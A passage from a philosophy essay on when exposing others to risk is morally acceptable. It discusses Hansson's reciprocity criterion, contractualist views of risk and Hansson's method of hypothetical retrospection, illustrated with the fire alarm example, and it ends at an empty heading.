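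This helps, but the company can also describe the kind of risk broadly. A veto over all chemical plants would leave hospitals without medicines, though a veto over this factory alone would not deprive anyone of a hospital. If the new factory makes garden furniture, the narrower description seems right. But somebody has to choose the description, and some cases will be much less clear. Steigleder makes a related complaint about proposals that rely on exchanges of different risks. He thinks that even if such an exchange would be fair, it is difficult to assess whether people's risks balance out.

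Hansson could answer that the difficulty should count against whoever imposes the risk. If a company cannot show that its neighbours get a fair return, it has not met its burden of justification. This burden is reasonable for a company with lawyers and toxicologists, but less reasonable for an ordinary driver, who can hardly work out the balance of risks for everyone she passes and has to rely on public rules that others have already justified.

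In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson argues that such rules should be made through politics. He opposes leaving decisions about risk to experts, partly because experts concentrate on what they can quantify, such as expected deaths and economic losses, and partly because successful decisions on controversial issues typically involve bargaining and compromise. He also rejects what he calls the technocratic dream, in which analysts apply the same standards to workplaces, railways, breast screening and chemicals, because the risks in each sector are connected to other questions about that sector.

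This is in tension with a criterion that requires us to look across sectors. To judge whether the risks from one kind of factory are a fair exchange for the benefits of another, we have to compare them somehow. The two positions are compatible if the comparison can be rough. A parliament can notice that one district has the airport, the incinerator and the chemical plant without converting all their risks into expected deaths. It will then have to argue in public about the boundary of the system. This is probably the best anyone can do, though it offers little protection to a minority that keeps losing the vote.

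### People who do not want the benefits

Driving seems to be the easiest case for reciprocity, but Steigleder objects that many pedestrians and cyclists never drive. A reviewer of Oberdiek's book for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, suggests that it may be too restrictive to condemn reciprocal risks whose benefits are widely shared, since most of us both impose risks and bear them. But the reviewer also notes that a pedestrian who never drives is more vulnerable, and concludes that an account of risk needs constraints of distributive justice.

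The reciprocity criterion can accommodate most such pedestrians because it does not require them to face or impose the same risk. Someone who never drives still eats food delivered by lorry and may one day need an ambulance. If she could drive but prefers to walk, the option to drive might also be worth something to her. This last argument does not apply to a blind person, who cannot drive. Hansson suggests that we can require an equitable system to remove or compensate for social inequalities caused by disease and disability. Here that might mean better public transport and crossings that are safe for blind people.

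Equal permission to impose a risk is not enough to override the right against it if some people cannot use that permission. *Victims, vectors and villains* (Jamrozik, Handfield and Selgelid, 2016) discusses people who refuse vaccination. Everyone may have the same legal freedom to refuse, but infants and people with suppressed immune systems cannot be vaccinated safely or effectively. They are also at the highest risk of severe disease, so they may be harmed by a freedom that is of no use to them.

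The criterion is harder to apply to someone who rejects all the benefits, such as a man who grows his own food, refuses modern medicine and wants nothing that comes by road. If his own values determine what is to his advantage, the traffic near his land fails the criterion, and he alone could stop it. But if we say that the traffic benefits him whatever he thinks, we are no longer treating him as the "sovereign individual" that Hansson wants to protect.

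Hansson's wording does not always rule out exceptions to this criterion. In the 2004 article, nobody may expose a person to a risk *unless* the system is equitable and works to her advantage, which makes this a necessary condition. In the encyclopedia, exposure can be acceptable *if* the condition is met, which leaves open whether something else could also justify it. The 2000 talk also allows for exceptional cases. The man's case may be one, since giving him a veto would deprive thousands of people of things they need. But his right would then be overridden because of what other people would lose, and the criterion was supposed to limit such reasons. At the very least, he has a strong claim that others keep the risk to him low, and perhaps that they build the road elsewhere if they easily can.

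### People who are not yet born

Future people cannot return the risks we impose on them. Radioactive waste that we bury may harm somebody in 500 years, but nothing she does can endanger us. Reciprocity between generations would have to work more like the custom in a mountain hut, where each party leaves firewood for the next. We live with dangers that earlier people left behind, but we also benefit from their medicine and bridges, and we can pass on a similar mixture.

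It is hard to say whether this mixture is to a future person's advantage. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies affect who will be born, because they change when people meet and have children. Without our nuclear power stations, the woman who lives near the waste would probably never have existed. So we cannot compare her life with the one she would have had without the power stations and conclude that they made her worse off. As long as her life is worth living, she seems to have no grounds to complain that the mixture is not to her advantage.

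The requirement of equity is more useful in this case. We can ask whether her generation gets a reasonable share of the benefits given the dangers we leave it, without comparing her with a version of herself in another history. If we use up the electricity and leave only the waste, that is unfair to whoever inherits it. Someone still has to speak for her when the decision is made, since she cannot bargain or vote.

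### What share is equitable?

Two systems can both work to everyone's advantage but distribute risks and benefits very differently. Suppose one plan for the town exposes everyone to a risk of 4 and provides a benefit of 8 in the east and 16 in the west. The risks are equal, but the net benefit is 4 in the east and 12 in the west. Another plan gives everyone a net benefit of 6, but people in the east bear a risk of 8 for a benefit of 14, while people in the west bear a risk of 1 for a benefit of 7.

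Hansson says that the person exposed has a right to a fair share of the advantages, which seems to favour the second plan. But Steigleder cites Hansson's 2003 article for the idea that an exchange is not unjust if the risks people impose on one another add up to the same potential for harm. This seems to favour the first plan. In practice, if only the final balance matters, a town can put all its dangerous industry in one district as long as it pays the residents enough. A small payment may make a large difference to the lives of poor residents, so it will usually be cheapest to endanger the poorest people.

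One could reply that such a system is not equitable, because the poverty that makes the payment attractive is itself unfair. I think this reply is right, but it makes the criterion depend on a theory of justice that Hansson does not provide.

He objected that rights theorists must bring in a probability limit from outside their theory, but someone could raise the same objection to his standard of equity.

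Unlike a probability limit, the equity criterion addresses the complaint behind the right against risk, which is that others are using a person for their own benefit. It also rules out some arrangements even without a full theory of justice. The two-class society and the unequal factories, for example, fail on any plausible standard. But people who disagree about justice will disagree about many ordinary cases, and the criterion will not settle those.

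Emergencies raise a further difficulty, because sending the repairman into the leaking gas plant exposes him to a 0.9 risk of death, and it is hard to see how that could be to his advantage. But one could also consider his prospects on the day he took the job. Suppose the plant requires whoever can stop a leak to go in, and a repairman has a 1 in 10,000 chance of facing such a leak in his whole career. His risk of death from the rule is then 0.9 × 0.0001, or 9 in 100,000, which good pay and a safer town might well outweigh.

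The criterion yields opposite results at these two times. Judging by the earlier time makes sense for firefighters, who know what the job involves and can choose a different one. It is less convincing for a repairman who never heard of the rule. A rule about when exposure is acceptable also does not settle what the factory should do when every option exposes someone unacceptably.

### Weighing risks within one life

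So far the example has given each person's risk as a single number, the expected loss. An eastsider's expected loss of 4 units might come from a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 4,000 units and a 999 in 1,000 chance of losing nothing. Suppose she is certain to gain 5 units in return. To decide whether the system works to her advantage, we have to appraise a mixture of possible outcomes, which is the mixture appraisal problem again, within a single life.

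The risk lowers her expected utility by 0.001 × 4,000 = 4 units and the benefit adds 5, so she gains 1 overall. But Hansson denies that rationality requires us to maximize expected utility in isolated cases, and a cautious person might not. Under the cautious version of Buchak's rule, which gives a bad outcome with probability q a weight of √q, the same risk counts as a loss of √0.001 × 4,000, or about 126 units, far more than the benefit of 5.

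If we judged systems ex post, hardly any would pass, because a system works against everyone it kills. We therefore have to judge each person's prospects ex ante, using some attitude to risk. If we use each person's own attitude, we have to consider 1,000 attitudes for a factory with 1,000 neighbours, and the most cautious neighbour may be able to close it. If we use a typical attitude, we are again asking what an average person would accept.

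Hansson mentions in a note that adding up one person's advantages and disadvantages also has problems, but he does not pursue the matter there. He takes it up in his 2013 book, where the chapter *Reflecting on the Future* deals with problems of risk that involve no conflict between people, such as those where the risk affects only the person who takes it or where a group shares the risks and benefits equally. His method of hypothetical retrospection is meant to help with these problems too. In his 2007 article he concentrates on decisions that affect others, but he notes that much of the method also applies to self-regarding decisions.

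Medical screening shows why this second task remains even when nobody is exploiting anyone. A woman who goes for screening may learn of a cancer early enough to survive it, or doctors may find and treat a tumour that would never have troubled her (overdiagnosis). In *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications*, Rogers, Entwistle and Carter (2019) discuss Hansson's approach as a way of assessing such risks, and mention that it draws attention to justice and to whether people accept the risks they face. Both matter when a health service designs a screening programme. But the woman has both the chance of benefit and the risk, so she cannot decide whether to go by considering fairness between people.

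The reciprocity criterion therefore makes the mixture appraisal problem smaller but does not remove it, as replacing it with the exemption problem might suggest. A planner no longer has to decide how many shorter journeys are worth one resident's life, only whether each resident's own prospects are good enough, and the planner can at least ask residents about that. Some will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster for a benefit that their neighbours would think too small to justify that risk.

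## Do contract theories give a better answer?

Contract theories judge rules by whether the people who live under them agree to them, or would agree under suitable conditions. On this view, others may expose me to a risk if I accept it, or if I could not reasonably object. A planner who asks residents whether a risk is worth it to them is reasoning in a somewhat similar way. Contract theories seem to protect each person, as rights do, without forbidding every risk, because people can agree to risks they find worthwhile.

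### Actual agreement

If everyone affected by a risk must actually agree to it, each of us has a veto. You could stop me from driving in your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal because the smoke is bad for my health. Hansson says we would block each other in "a society of stalemates".

People can also veto doing nothing when that would put them at risk. If a town has to replace an old power station, the people near each proposed site can refuse to have it there, but hospital patients can refuse the danger of being left without electricity. People could sell their vetoes, but a driver would have to bargain with everyone along her route, and the last person to agree could demand almost everything the journey was worth to her.

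### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Many contract theorists therefore ask what people would agree to in an imaginary situation. John Rawls placed the choosers behind a "veil of ignorance", where they select the basic framework of their society without knowing who they will be in it, or even how likely they are to occupy any given position. He argued that they would use maximin and choose the society whose worst position is the least bad. John Harsanyi, who had discussed the problem before Rawls, assumed that the choosers do know the probabilities. If a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each chooser has a 20 per cent chance of becoming one. Harsanyi's choosers select the society with the highest expected utility.

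The two theories give opposite answers for the town with two factories. The equal factories leave everyone with a net benefit of 6, while the unequal ones leave the eastsiders with 1 and the westsiders with 19. Harsanyi's choosers would want the unequal factories, because an even chance of 1 or 19 averages 10. If we apply maximin to the same figures, the equal factories are better, because the worst-off get 6 instead of 1.

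Hansson concludes that the contract itself does not solve the problem. Nobody has shown that choosers who follow different decision rules would agree about risks, and if they agree only because they all follow the same rule, then that rule has solved the problem. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that real uncertainties are quite unlike not knowing one's own place in society, so imagining such ignorance gives us no extra help in judging them.

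This slightly understates the veil's value, since it at least stops the westsiders from choosing the unequal factories because they live in the west. But impartial people can still disagree about how cautious to be, and the planner's difficulty was that residents with the same prospects might disagree about this.

### Scanlon's contractualism

T. M. Scanlon's theory, usually called contractualism, has no veil of ignorance. People know who they are, and they consider one another's interests because they want to be able to justify their conduct to everyone. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, whether an objection is reasonable depends on the alternatives. I cannot reasonably reject a principle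 that burdens me if every alternative would burden someone else more.

Contractualists also refuse to add up different people's complaints. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing a man called Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is that he would die, and the strongest complaint on the other side is about slight discomfort, so killing him is wrong however many people it would spare. The complaints belong to "standpoints", meaning they reflect what people in a given position normally have reason to want.

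This theory seems to escape Hansson's objection, since nobody is gambling on who they will turn out to be. It also rules out the kind of calculation he dislikes in risk analysis. But in Bob's case everybody knows what will happen. When the outcome is uncertain, contractualists have to decide whether to consider people's complaints before or after the risk has turned into harm.

### Complaints after the event

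Suppose a careful driver kills a man walking his dog. In a city with millions of drivers, such deaths are bound to happen. The man had benefited from cars all his life, but he would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive. On the ex post view, his complaint has the full weight of an early death, even though nobody could have known beforehand that he would be the victim. It outweighs any single person's complaint about having to live without cars, and contractualists do not add those complaints together. Contractualists who take the ex post view would therefore have to forbid driving, along with nearly every other useful activity that will eventually kill somebody.

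Endörfer softens this a little by applying the ex post view only to foreseeable harm, which is harm that at least one person is almost certain to suffer. Endörfer suggests a rough threshold of a 1/n risk to each person in a population of n. That seems too low, because if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63 per cent. At a risk of 5/n each, it would be over 99 per cent.

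Wherever the threshold lies, on the ex post view whether an activity is permitted depends heavily on how many people are exposed, even though each person's own situation is the same whatever the number. If 100 people each face a 1 in a million risk of death, probably nobody will die, and the activity may go ahead. If ten million people each face that risk, about ten will die, and the activity is forbidden unless stopping it would be at least as bad for someone.

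### Complaints before the event

Ex ante contractualists consider people's prospects at the time of the decision and discount each complaint by the probability of the harm. A 1 in a million risk of death then gives someone only a slight complaint, which the inconvenience of living without cars can easily outweigh.

Johann Frick defends this view with a case about vaccines, which Rüger (2018) discusses in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill one million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying because the vaccine does not work. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified by their genes.

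Rüger supposes that a healthy life is worth 10 units, a life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 2 is then worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, and Vaccine 1 is worth 8. For each option, the table shows how much the worst-off child loses compared with the other option.

| Choice and view | Largest loss under Vaccine 1 | Largest loss under the alternative | Better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
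| 1 or 2, ex post | 2 | 8 | Vaccine 1 |
| 1 or 2, ex ante | 1.99 | None | Vaccine 2 |
| 1 or 3, ex post | 2 | 8 | Vaccine 1 |
| 1 or 3, ex ante | 2 | 8 | Vaccine 1 |

Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 starts with a single child, Ann. If she were the only patient and we cared only about her, we would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of each of the other children. If we choose it for all of them, about 1,000 will die, but we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child, given what we knew. We could not say this if we chose Vaccine 1.

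The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that ex ante contractualism collapses into utilitarianism when everyone faces the same risks and benefits. The choice between Vaccines 1 and 2 is such a case, and a utilitarian would also choose Vaccine 2. But a utilitarian would consider Vaccine 3 just as good, because it leads to the same expected number of deaths. Frick rejects Vaccine 3 because the 1,000 identified children have nothing to gain from it, so his view still protects people whose prospects are much worse than everyone else's.

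It offers much less protection when everyone's prospects are alike. A 0.1 per cent risk of death is a loss of only 0.01 units for each child. If Vaccine 1 left every child with a small scar, a loss of 0.02 units, instead of a paralysed leg, Vaccine 2 would still be better for each of them, and about 1,000 children would die so that the rest could avoid a scar. Parents do take small risks with their children's lives for minor benefits, such as when they drive them to the beach. But a contractualist would never let one identified child die to spare the others a scar, however many there were.

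### Does it matter whether we know who will die?

Rüger makes a similar objection with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy boxes. The heavy glass would stop the bullets, but splinters would disfigure the 25 hostages for life and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

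Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, so each hostage has a 1/26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52. Ex ante contractualists must therefore let him kill the person in the ordinary box, although the only difference is that nobody can see who that person is. With fewer than 20 heavy boxes they would save that person, so the number of people facing the lesser harm now matters. Frick accepts that numbers can matter here, because they change each person's own prospects. Rüger thinks this is just the kind of adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid.

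The result also depends on measuring prospects by expected utility. Under the cautious version of Buchak's rule, each hostage's prospects are worth about 8.0 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.5 if he shoots at the others, so very cautious hostages would all prefer to risk being disfigured. The choice of decision rule therefore determines whether the person in the ordinary box lives, which means Hansson's objection applies to ex ante contractualism after all.

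On Frick's view, whether Vaccine 3 is permissible also depends on whether we know whom it will fail. Rüger imagines that doctors have tested all the children and found that the vaccine will not work for exactly 1,000 of them, but then lost the names. Each child now has the same prospects as with Vaccine 2, so the vaccine is permissible. If the doctors recovered the names, it would become impermissible, though neither the vaccine nor the children had changed. Frick discusses a similar case in which the test is possible but very expensive. He thinks we can justify the vaccine to each child by pointing out that there are limits to what we can be expected to spend on finding out more about them. That is reasonable for an expensive test, but it doesn't explain why losing a list should make the vaccine easier to justify.

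*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to discount complaints only by objective risk, not by risk that reflects what we don't know. This would presumably protect the 1,000 children even if the doctors had lost their names, because their genes already determine that the vaccine won't help them. But it may remove most of the discounting that makes the ex ante view attractive, because a driver's chance of hitting someone may mostly reflect what she doesn't know. Stephen Perry thought this was true of risk in general. Rüger doubts there are any objective probabilities at the physical level, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them.

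In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die unless we rescue him. The same money could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent each, which would save two lives on average. An ex ante contractualist would say that we should rescue Jones, because his complaint about certain death is much stronger than any other miner's complaint about an extra 2 per cent risk. This reasoning seems to justify the greater concern that people usually show for identified victims, which Hansson found hard to defend.

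The same reasoning implies that we should rescue Jones if there were 1,000 other miners and the money would save 20 of them on average. Frick admits that his view "goes too far" here and suggests that we should also consider the total loss of life. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could add the same consideration to their theory, and that contractualism loses much of its value if its supporters turn to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

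Frick also argues that the ex post view would require us to abandon Jones even when there are only 100 other miners, since two deaths outweigh one. Rüger points out that the chance of saving at least two of them is only about 60 per cent, and that ex post contractualists can take this into account.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by Sophia Reibetanz that raises the opposite difficulty. One hundred people are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine, and only one other person can disarm it. If she does, she will certainly catch pneumonia. If she doesn't, one of the workers will certainly suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has a 1 per cent chance of being the victim, so each has an ex ante complaint of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while hers is 1. On the ex ante view she may therefore refuse, though most people would think she should disarm the mine.

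Some philosophers combine the two views because of another pair of cases, which the encyclopedia takes from Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian it killed. But they would not let an ambulance driver refuse to brake for a pedestrian in front of her, even if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Either policy could improve everyone's prospects in advance, so the difference is hard to explain on the ex ante view. According to the encyclopedia, most contractualists now favour either the ex ante view or a combination of the two. Scanlon originally judged complaints ex post but later changed his position. Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an earlier version of Frick's article for the change.

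### When one group gets all the benefits

Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 works because that vaccine is the best option for every child. Endörfer considers routine activities that benefit one group and only endanger another. The main example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and never flies. Ten million people like him each have a 1 in a million lifetime chance of being injured by falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be injured. Jeb is one of them and loses an arm.

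Endörfer says that ex ante contractualists would still permit the flights, since a passenger loses more by giving up air travel than Jeb loses by facing such a small risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeb could reasonably object because he bears a risk and gets nothing in return. Endörfer's conclusion follows more closely from Scanlon's rule, which compares Jeb's burden with other people's and does not require him to benefit. The encyclopedia suggests answering Jeb with a broader principle, since he too benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own goals. But this is like the factory owner's counting hospitals as a return for the fumes. Jeb could have that freedom even if the planes took another route.

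The philosopher Rahul Kumar, who devised Jeb's case, would permit the flights only if airlines took due care and people injured by them could claim compensation. Endörfer asks whether an ex ante contractualist can require this compensation. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate someone for losing an arm. Airlines could promise that sum to everyone who is injured, or they could give each person at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Either scheme would cost about $5 million and be worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. Someone neutral about risk has no reason to prefer the promise, and would give it up for a dollar in advance. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already been paid.

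McCarthy used the same equivalence to argue that a driver who promises to pay for any injury need not also pay everyone she endangers. Endörfer's example shows that the equivalence can equally support excusing her from paying the people she injures.

An ex ante contractualist could reply that most people are cautious and would rather have the promise. Endörfer answers that a larger advance payment, for example $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 each if 100 million passengers shared the bill, which is a substantial burden. But a few dollars would probably persuade many people to accept a 1 in a million risk without insurance, so the objection doesn't depend on such a large payment.

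Another reply is that we have a duty to help injured people whether or not we owe them compensation. If this duty only requires us to take Jeb to hospital, Endörfer thinks we are still being callous, because we could easily do much more. But if it requires us to give him the equivalent of $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit the flights too, since nobody would be left with a serious complaint. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, which was that it permits more.

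Endörfer therefore prefers the ex post view with full compensation for victims. This would not allow people to shoot at strangers' legs and then pay them, because anyone could object to that treatment whatever the payment. The flights would be permissible as long as the compensation was not too expensive for those who had to pay it. Compensation also requires finding the victims. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical causes a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so the company responsible could identify the people it had harmed. In his leukaemia example, the company would have to pay every patient to be sure of compensating its victims.

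No payment can compensate someone who dies. If the falling parts killed people, Endörfer would permit the flights only if they prevented more deaths or comparable harms than they caused, as speeding ambulances may do. Otherwise, perhaps airlines should not fly over residential areas. Endörfer accepts that this is demanding, but argues that a theory may be demanding in order to prevent foreseeable deaths.

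### Contractualism and reciprocity

Ex ante contractualism often agrees with Hansson's reciprocity criterion. Both allow ordinary driving and the two equal factories. They disagree about the single factory that exposes each eastsider to a risk of 4 and gives each westsider a benefit of 10. Hansson forbids it because the eastsiders get nothing. If only the size of people's gains and losses counts, an ex ante contractualist permits it, because a westsider's complaint about losing 10 is stronger than an eastsider's complaint about a risk of 4. Scanlon allows people to object that a principle treats them unfairly, so a contractualist could also reject the factory. But the contractualist would then need an account of fairness, as Hansson's criterion does.

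Contractualism has an advantage when every option puts somebody in serious danger, because it compares people's complaints. At the leaking gas plant, an ex ante contractualist would spare the repairman, since his 0.9 risk of death gives him a complaint 900 times as strong as any neighbour's, whose risk is 0.001. But about ten neighbours would then die, and the ex ante contractualist would still spare him if there were a million neighbours and about 1,000 would die. On the ex post view, his death and a neighbour's are equally bad, so contractualists who let numbers break ties would send him in.

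Hansson's approach is better for a group that gains nothing from the flights. The people under the flight path would be entitled to a share of the benefits, such as a yearly payment from the airlines, before anyone was hurt. Endörfer's full compensation would only leave Jeb no worse off than if nobody had flown over him. Overriding Jeb's right does not cancel it, so Hansson can also explain why the airlines would still owe him compensation after the accident, even if they had already paid him to accept the risk.

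If Jeb doesn't want the airlines' money, he might be able to stop the flights, like the man who wants nothing that comes by road. Contractualists can avoid this by asking what people in his position normally have reason to want. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Jeb has thought carefully about how he wants to live, and that dismissing his view as unreasonable may fail to respect him. Moving the flight path would respect him more, at least if the planes did not then fly over someone else who felt the same way.

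## How does hypothetical retrospection work?

Paying people in advance for a risk may seem less fair once one of them, like Jeb, loses an arm. In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, Hansson sees a similar weakness in expected utility. After a serious accident, the calculation seems much less satisfactory, even if it allowed for that accident. Companies seldom defend an accident as part of a policy that does more good than harm overall, even though consistent use of expected utility would often require it. Instead, they usually admit that they should have done more to prevent the accident or claim that someone else was to blame. Accident investigators don't defend the calculation either, since they are instructed to find out what happened, why it happened and how to avoid a similar event. Hansson concludes that maximising expected utility is, in a practical sense, "not a stable strategy".

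What companies say is weak evidence, because a company facing lawsuits and angry customers has reasons to apologise or blame a supplier, whatever its managers think. Some organisations do defend the harm they cause. Health authorities say that a vaccine's benefits outweigh its rare serious side effects, and they still say so after a patient suffers one. But a vaccine usually protects the people who take it. A factory manager who gave the same answer to an injured neighbour would be telling her that other people's gains were worth her injury. If managers foresee that they couldn't say this to her, they have a reason to reconsider before exposing her to the risk.

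### Why regret is a poor guide

Hansson wants people to make decisions that they can still defend afterwards, whatever happens. He starts from what he calls the foresight argument, in which we remind someone of the later effects of what they are about to do. A person who is about to drink too much can roughly foresee the next morning, and may stop for that reason. People often put the argument in terms of regret, as when they warn a friend that she will be sorry.

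A choice with an uncertain outcome may lead to several branches, and may look different from each of them. Often, every option leads to regret in at least one branch. Hansson imagines that you turn down an offer to invest your savings in a high-risk company, which then booms and makes its shareholders rich. You may wish you had invested and still think you were right not to, given what you knew. If you had invested and the company had failed, you would probably have regretted that too.

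Rawls suggested that a rational person always acts so that he need never blame himself, however things turn out. Bernard Williams criticised him for ignoring changes in people's preferences, and Humberstone and Weirich later argued that it can be rational to do something one knows one will regret. Hansson thinks that several writers came close to his method but gave up because avoiding regret was an implausible aim.

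Hansson restricts what the imagined judgement may take into account. You may use only what you knew when you chose, so the relevant criticism is "given what I knew then, I should have invested", not "given what I know now". You also apply the moral values you hold when you decide, even if you expect them to change. A young manager who expects to care less about safety after 20 years in the business can't use that expectation to justify a dangerous decision today. Hansson treats personal preferences differently because it is often reasonable to allow for changes in them, though he admits that the distinction between preferences and moral values isn't always clear.

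The judgement also covers everything that happens between the decision and the imagined moment, not just the final result. Suppose a company lies to its neighbours about a leak but repairs it before anybody falls ill. The company is still accountable for the lie.

### Finding the branches that are hardest to defend

The procedure begins with the available alternatives, because Hansson evaluates a decision only in relation to what else one could have done. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that, on this view, to choose A is to choose A instead of B.

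The next step is to look for the branches in which each alternative would be hardest to defend. Nobody can consider every branch, so Hansson recommends searching the way a scientist tries to refute a hypothesis. Suppose a town has to decide whether to store chlorine near a school to disinfect its drinking water. The council has to imagine defending the decision to store it there after a tank leaks during lessons, and defending the decision to do without chlorine to people who have fallen ill from the water. Looking for the worst case only under the more frightening alternative would bias the comparison.

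One then picks a moment in each branch from which to look back. Hansson calls the branch and the moment together a viewpoint. The viewpoints should be comparable where possible. His example is a choice between 10,000 euros a month from now and a lottery ticket that has a 50 per cent chance of winning 30,000 euros a year from now. After a month, the person who took the money has it, while the person who took the ticket doesn't yet know whether it has won. So it is better to look back after a year, when the result is known in every branch. Someone whose ticket has lost can then point out that it was worth 15,000 euros on average. That may be a good defence if she wanted the money for a holiday, but a poor one if her children needed it for food.

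The search could go on indefinitely, but Hansson thinks it usually need not go far. The further ahead we look, the less we know about what difference our choice will make, and so the less reason we generally have to prefer one branch to another. Buried nuclear waste may be an exception, because we can foresee that it will still be dangerous in several hundred years. Hansson allows an imaginary judge with the same moral standards to replace the decision-makers at viewpoints where they are no longer around.

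From each viewpoint, one asks whether the choice was morally acceptable. One should choose an alternative that is acceptable from every viewpoint that may follow it, if there is one. It need not be the best alternative, so several may qualify. If every alternative is unacceptable from some viewpoint, one should choose the alternative that is least unacceptable when each is judged from its worst viewpoint.

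### The fire alarm and the sprinklers

In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a building that he uses only temporarily, and the alarm never goes off. He may still consider the decision right, because he had to allow for branches in which the alarm would have saved lives. Now suppose that there is a fire. The owner may regret that he didn't install sprinklers, which would have been highly effective but much more expensive. He can still defend his decision, because he also had to consider the far more probable branch in which there was no fire and the cost of sprinklers would have prevented other investments.

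Both defences refer to branches other than the one that occurred. This makes it feasible to look for a choice that is acceptable from every viewpoint. The owner can use the same arguments before he decides, since they don't depend on anything he learns later.

Hansson also states the rule formally. Let A be the set of alternatives and V the set of viewpoints, and let f(a, v) be the degree to which alternative a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v. If f(a, v) = 0, the choice violates none. The rule is to choose an alternative a such that, for every alternative a′ in A:

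max f(a, v) ≤ max f(a′, v)

where each maximum is taken over the viewpoints in V. In other words, one finds the largest value of f for each alternative and chooses an alternative for which this value is smallest.

Hansson doesn't give any values for the factory, so the ones in the table are only illustrations. They are based on the assumptions that the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000 and that sprinklers would use up the money for safety guards on machines elsewhere in the factory.

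| Alternative | f if there is no fire | f if there is a fire | Largest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Fire alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sprinklers | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The owner should install the alarm, because it is the only alternative he could defend in both branches. Leaving the building unprotected gets a 3 even if there is no fire, since he would have left people without a warning system and merely been lucky. The sprinklers get a 4 because he would have left workers at risk from unguarded machines to protect against a very improbable fire.

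The two values for an alternative can differ even though the owner had the same information in both branches. Hansson's explanation is that a serious accident nearly always teaches us something about our earlier decision. If there is a fire, the owner has reason to ask whether he was ever justified in thinking it so improbable. That doubt counts more heavily against having had no protection, and makes the sprinklers somewhat easier to defend.

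For the same reason, Hansson doubts that we can always find an alternative that is acceptable in every branch. After a serious accident, it would rarely be appropriate to say that nobody should have done anything differently. But preventing every such accident might require measures so costly and cumbersome that they would be unacceptable in the much more probable branches where no accident happens. He considers this a kind of moral dilemma, in which no alternative is fully acceptable but some may be better than others.

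Suppose the building has narrow stairs, and in the branch with a fire two workers hear the alarm but can't get out in time. The owner knew about the stairs, so the alarm gets a 3 in that branch. If the other values stay the same, the largest values are 8 for no protection, 3 for the alarm and 4 for the sprinklers. The owner should still choose the alarm, although he would be open to some moral criticism after a fire. If the sprinklers then became so cheap that he could also afford most of the guards, the values for the sprinklers might fall to 1 without a fire and 0 with one. He should then choose the sprinklers.

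The rule depends only on the order of the values. If we replaced 3, 4 and 8 with 30, 31 and 500, the owner would make the same choice. He has to judge which of two decisions would be harder to defend, but not how much harder. To use expected utility, he would also have to say how many times worse one loss is than another. Even so, Hansson describes his formula as "somewhat overexact". The judgements it compares have to come from moral argument.

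Computer versions of the method use a different fallback when no action is acceptable in every branch. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) select the action least likely to lead to a valid criticism. In the example with the cheaper sprinklers, this rule would favour the alarm, because the alarm is open to criticism only if there is a fire (1 case in 1,000), while the sprinklers are open to slight criticism in the other 999 cases.

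### Why the rule is not maximin

Hansson's rule resembles maximin, except that it compares how hard the choices would be to defend instead of how bad their worst outcomes are. A choice can therefore lead to a terrible outcome and still have an f of 0.

If a fire without sprinklers is the worst thing that can happen, maximin requires the owner to install sprinklers even if the chance of a fire is one in a billion. Hansson points out that the standard version of maximin can't use information about probabilities. His own formula doesn't mention probabilities either, but whoever judges f(a, v) should take into account what was known about them at the time of the decision.

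Suppose the chance of a fire were 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 1,000. The possible outcomes would be the same, so maximin would still favour sprinklers. But after a fire, an owner who had chosen the alarm could no longer defend his choice by saying that the branch without a fire had been much more probable. The alarm's value in the branch with a fire might rise from 0 to 6, and the sprinklers might now be acceptable in both branches. Hansson's rule would then favour sprinklers too.

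### Arguments from probability

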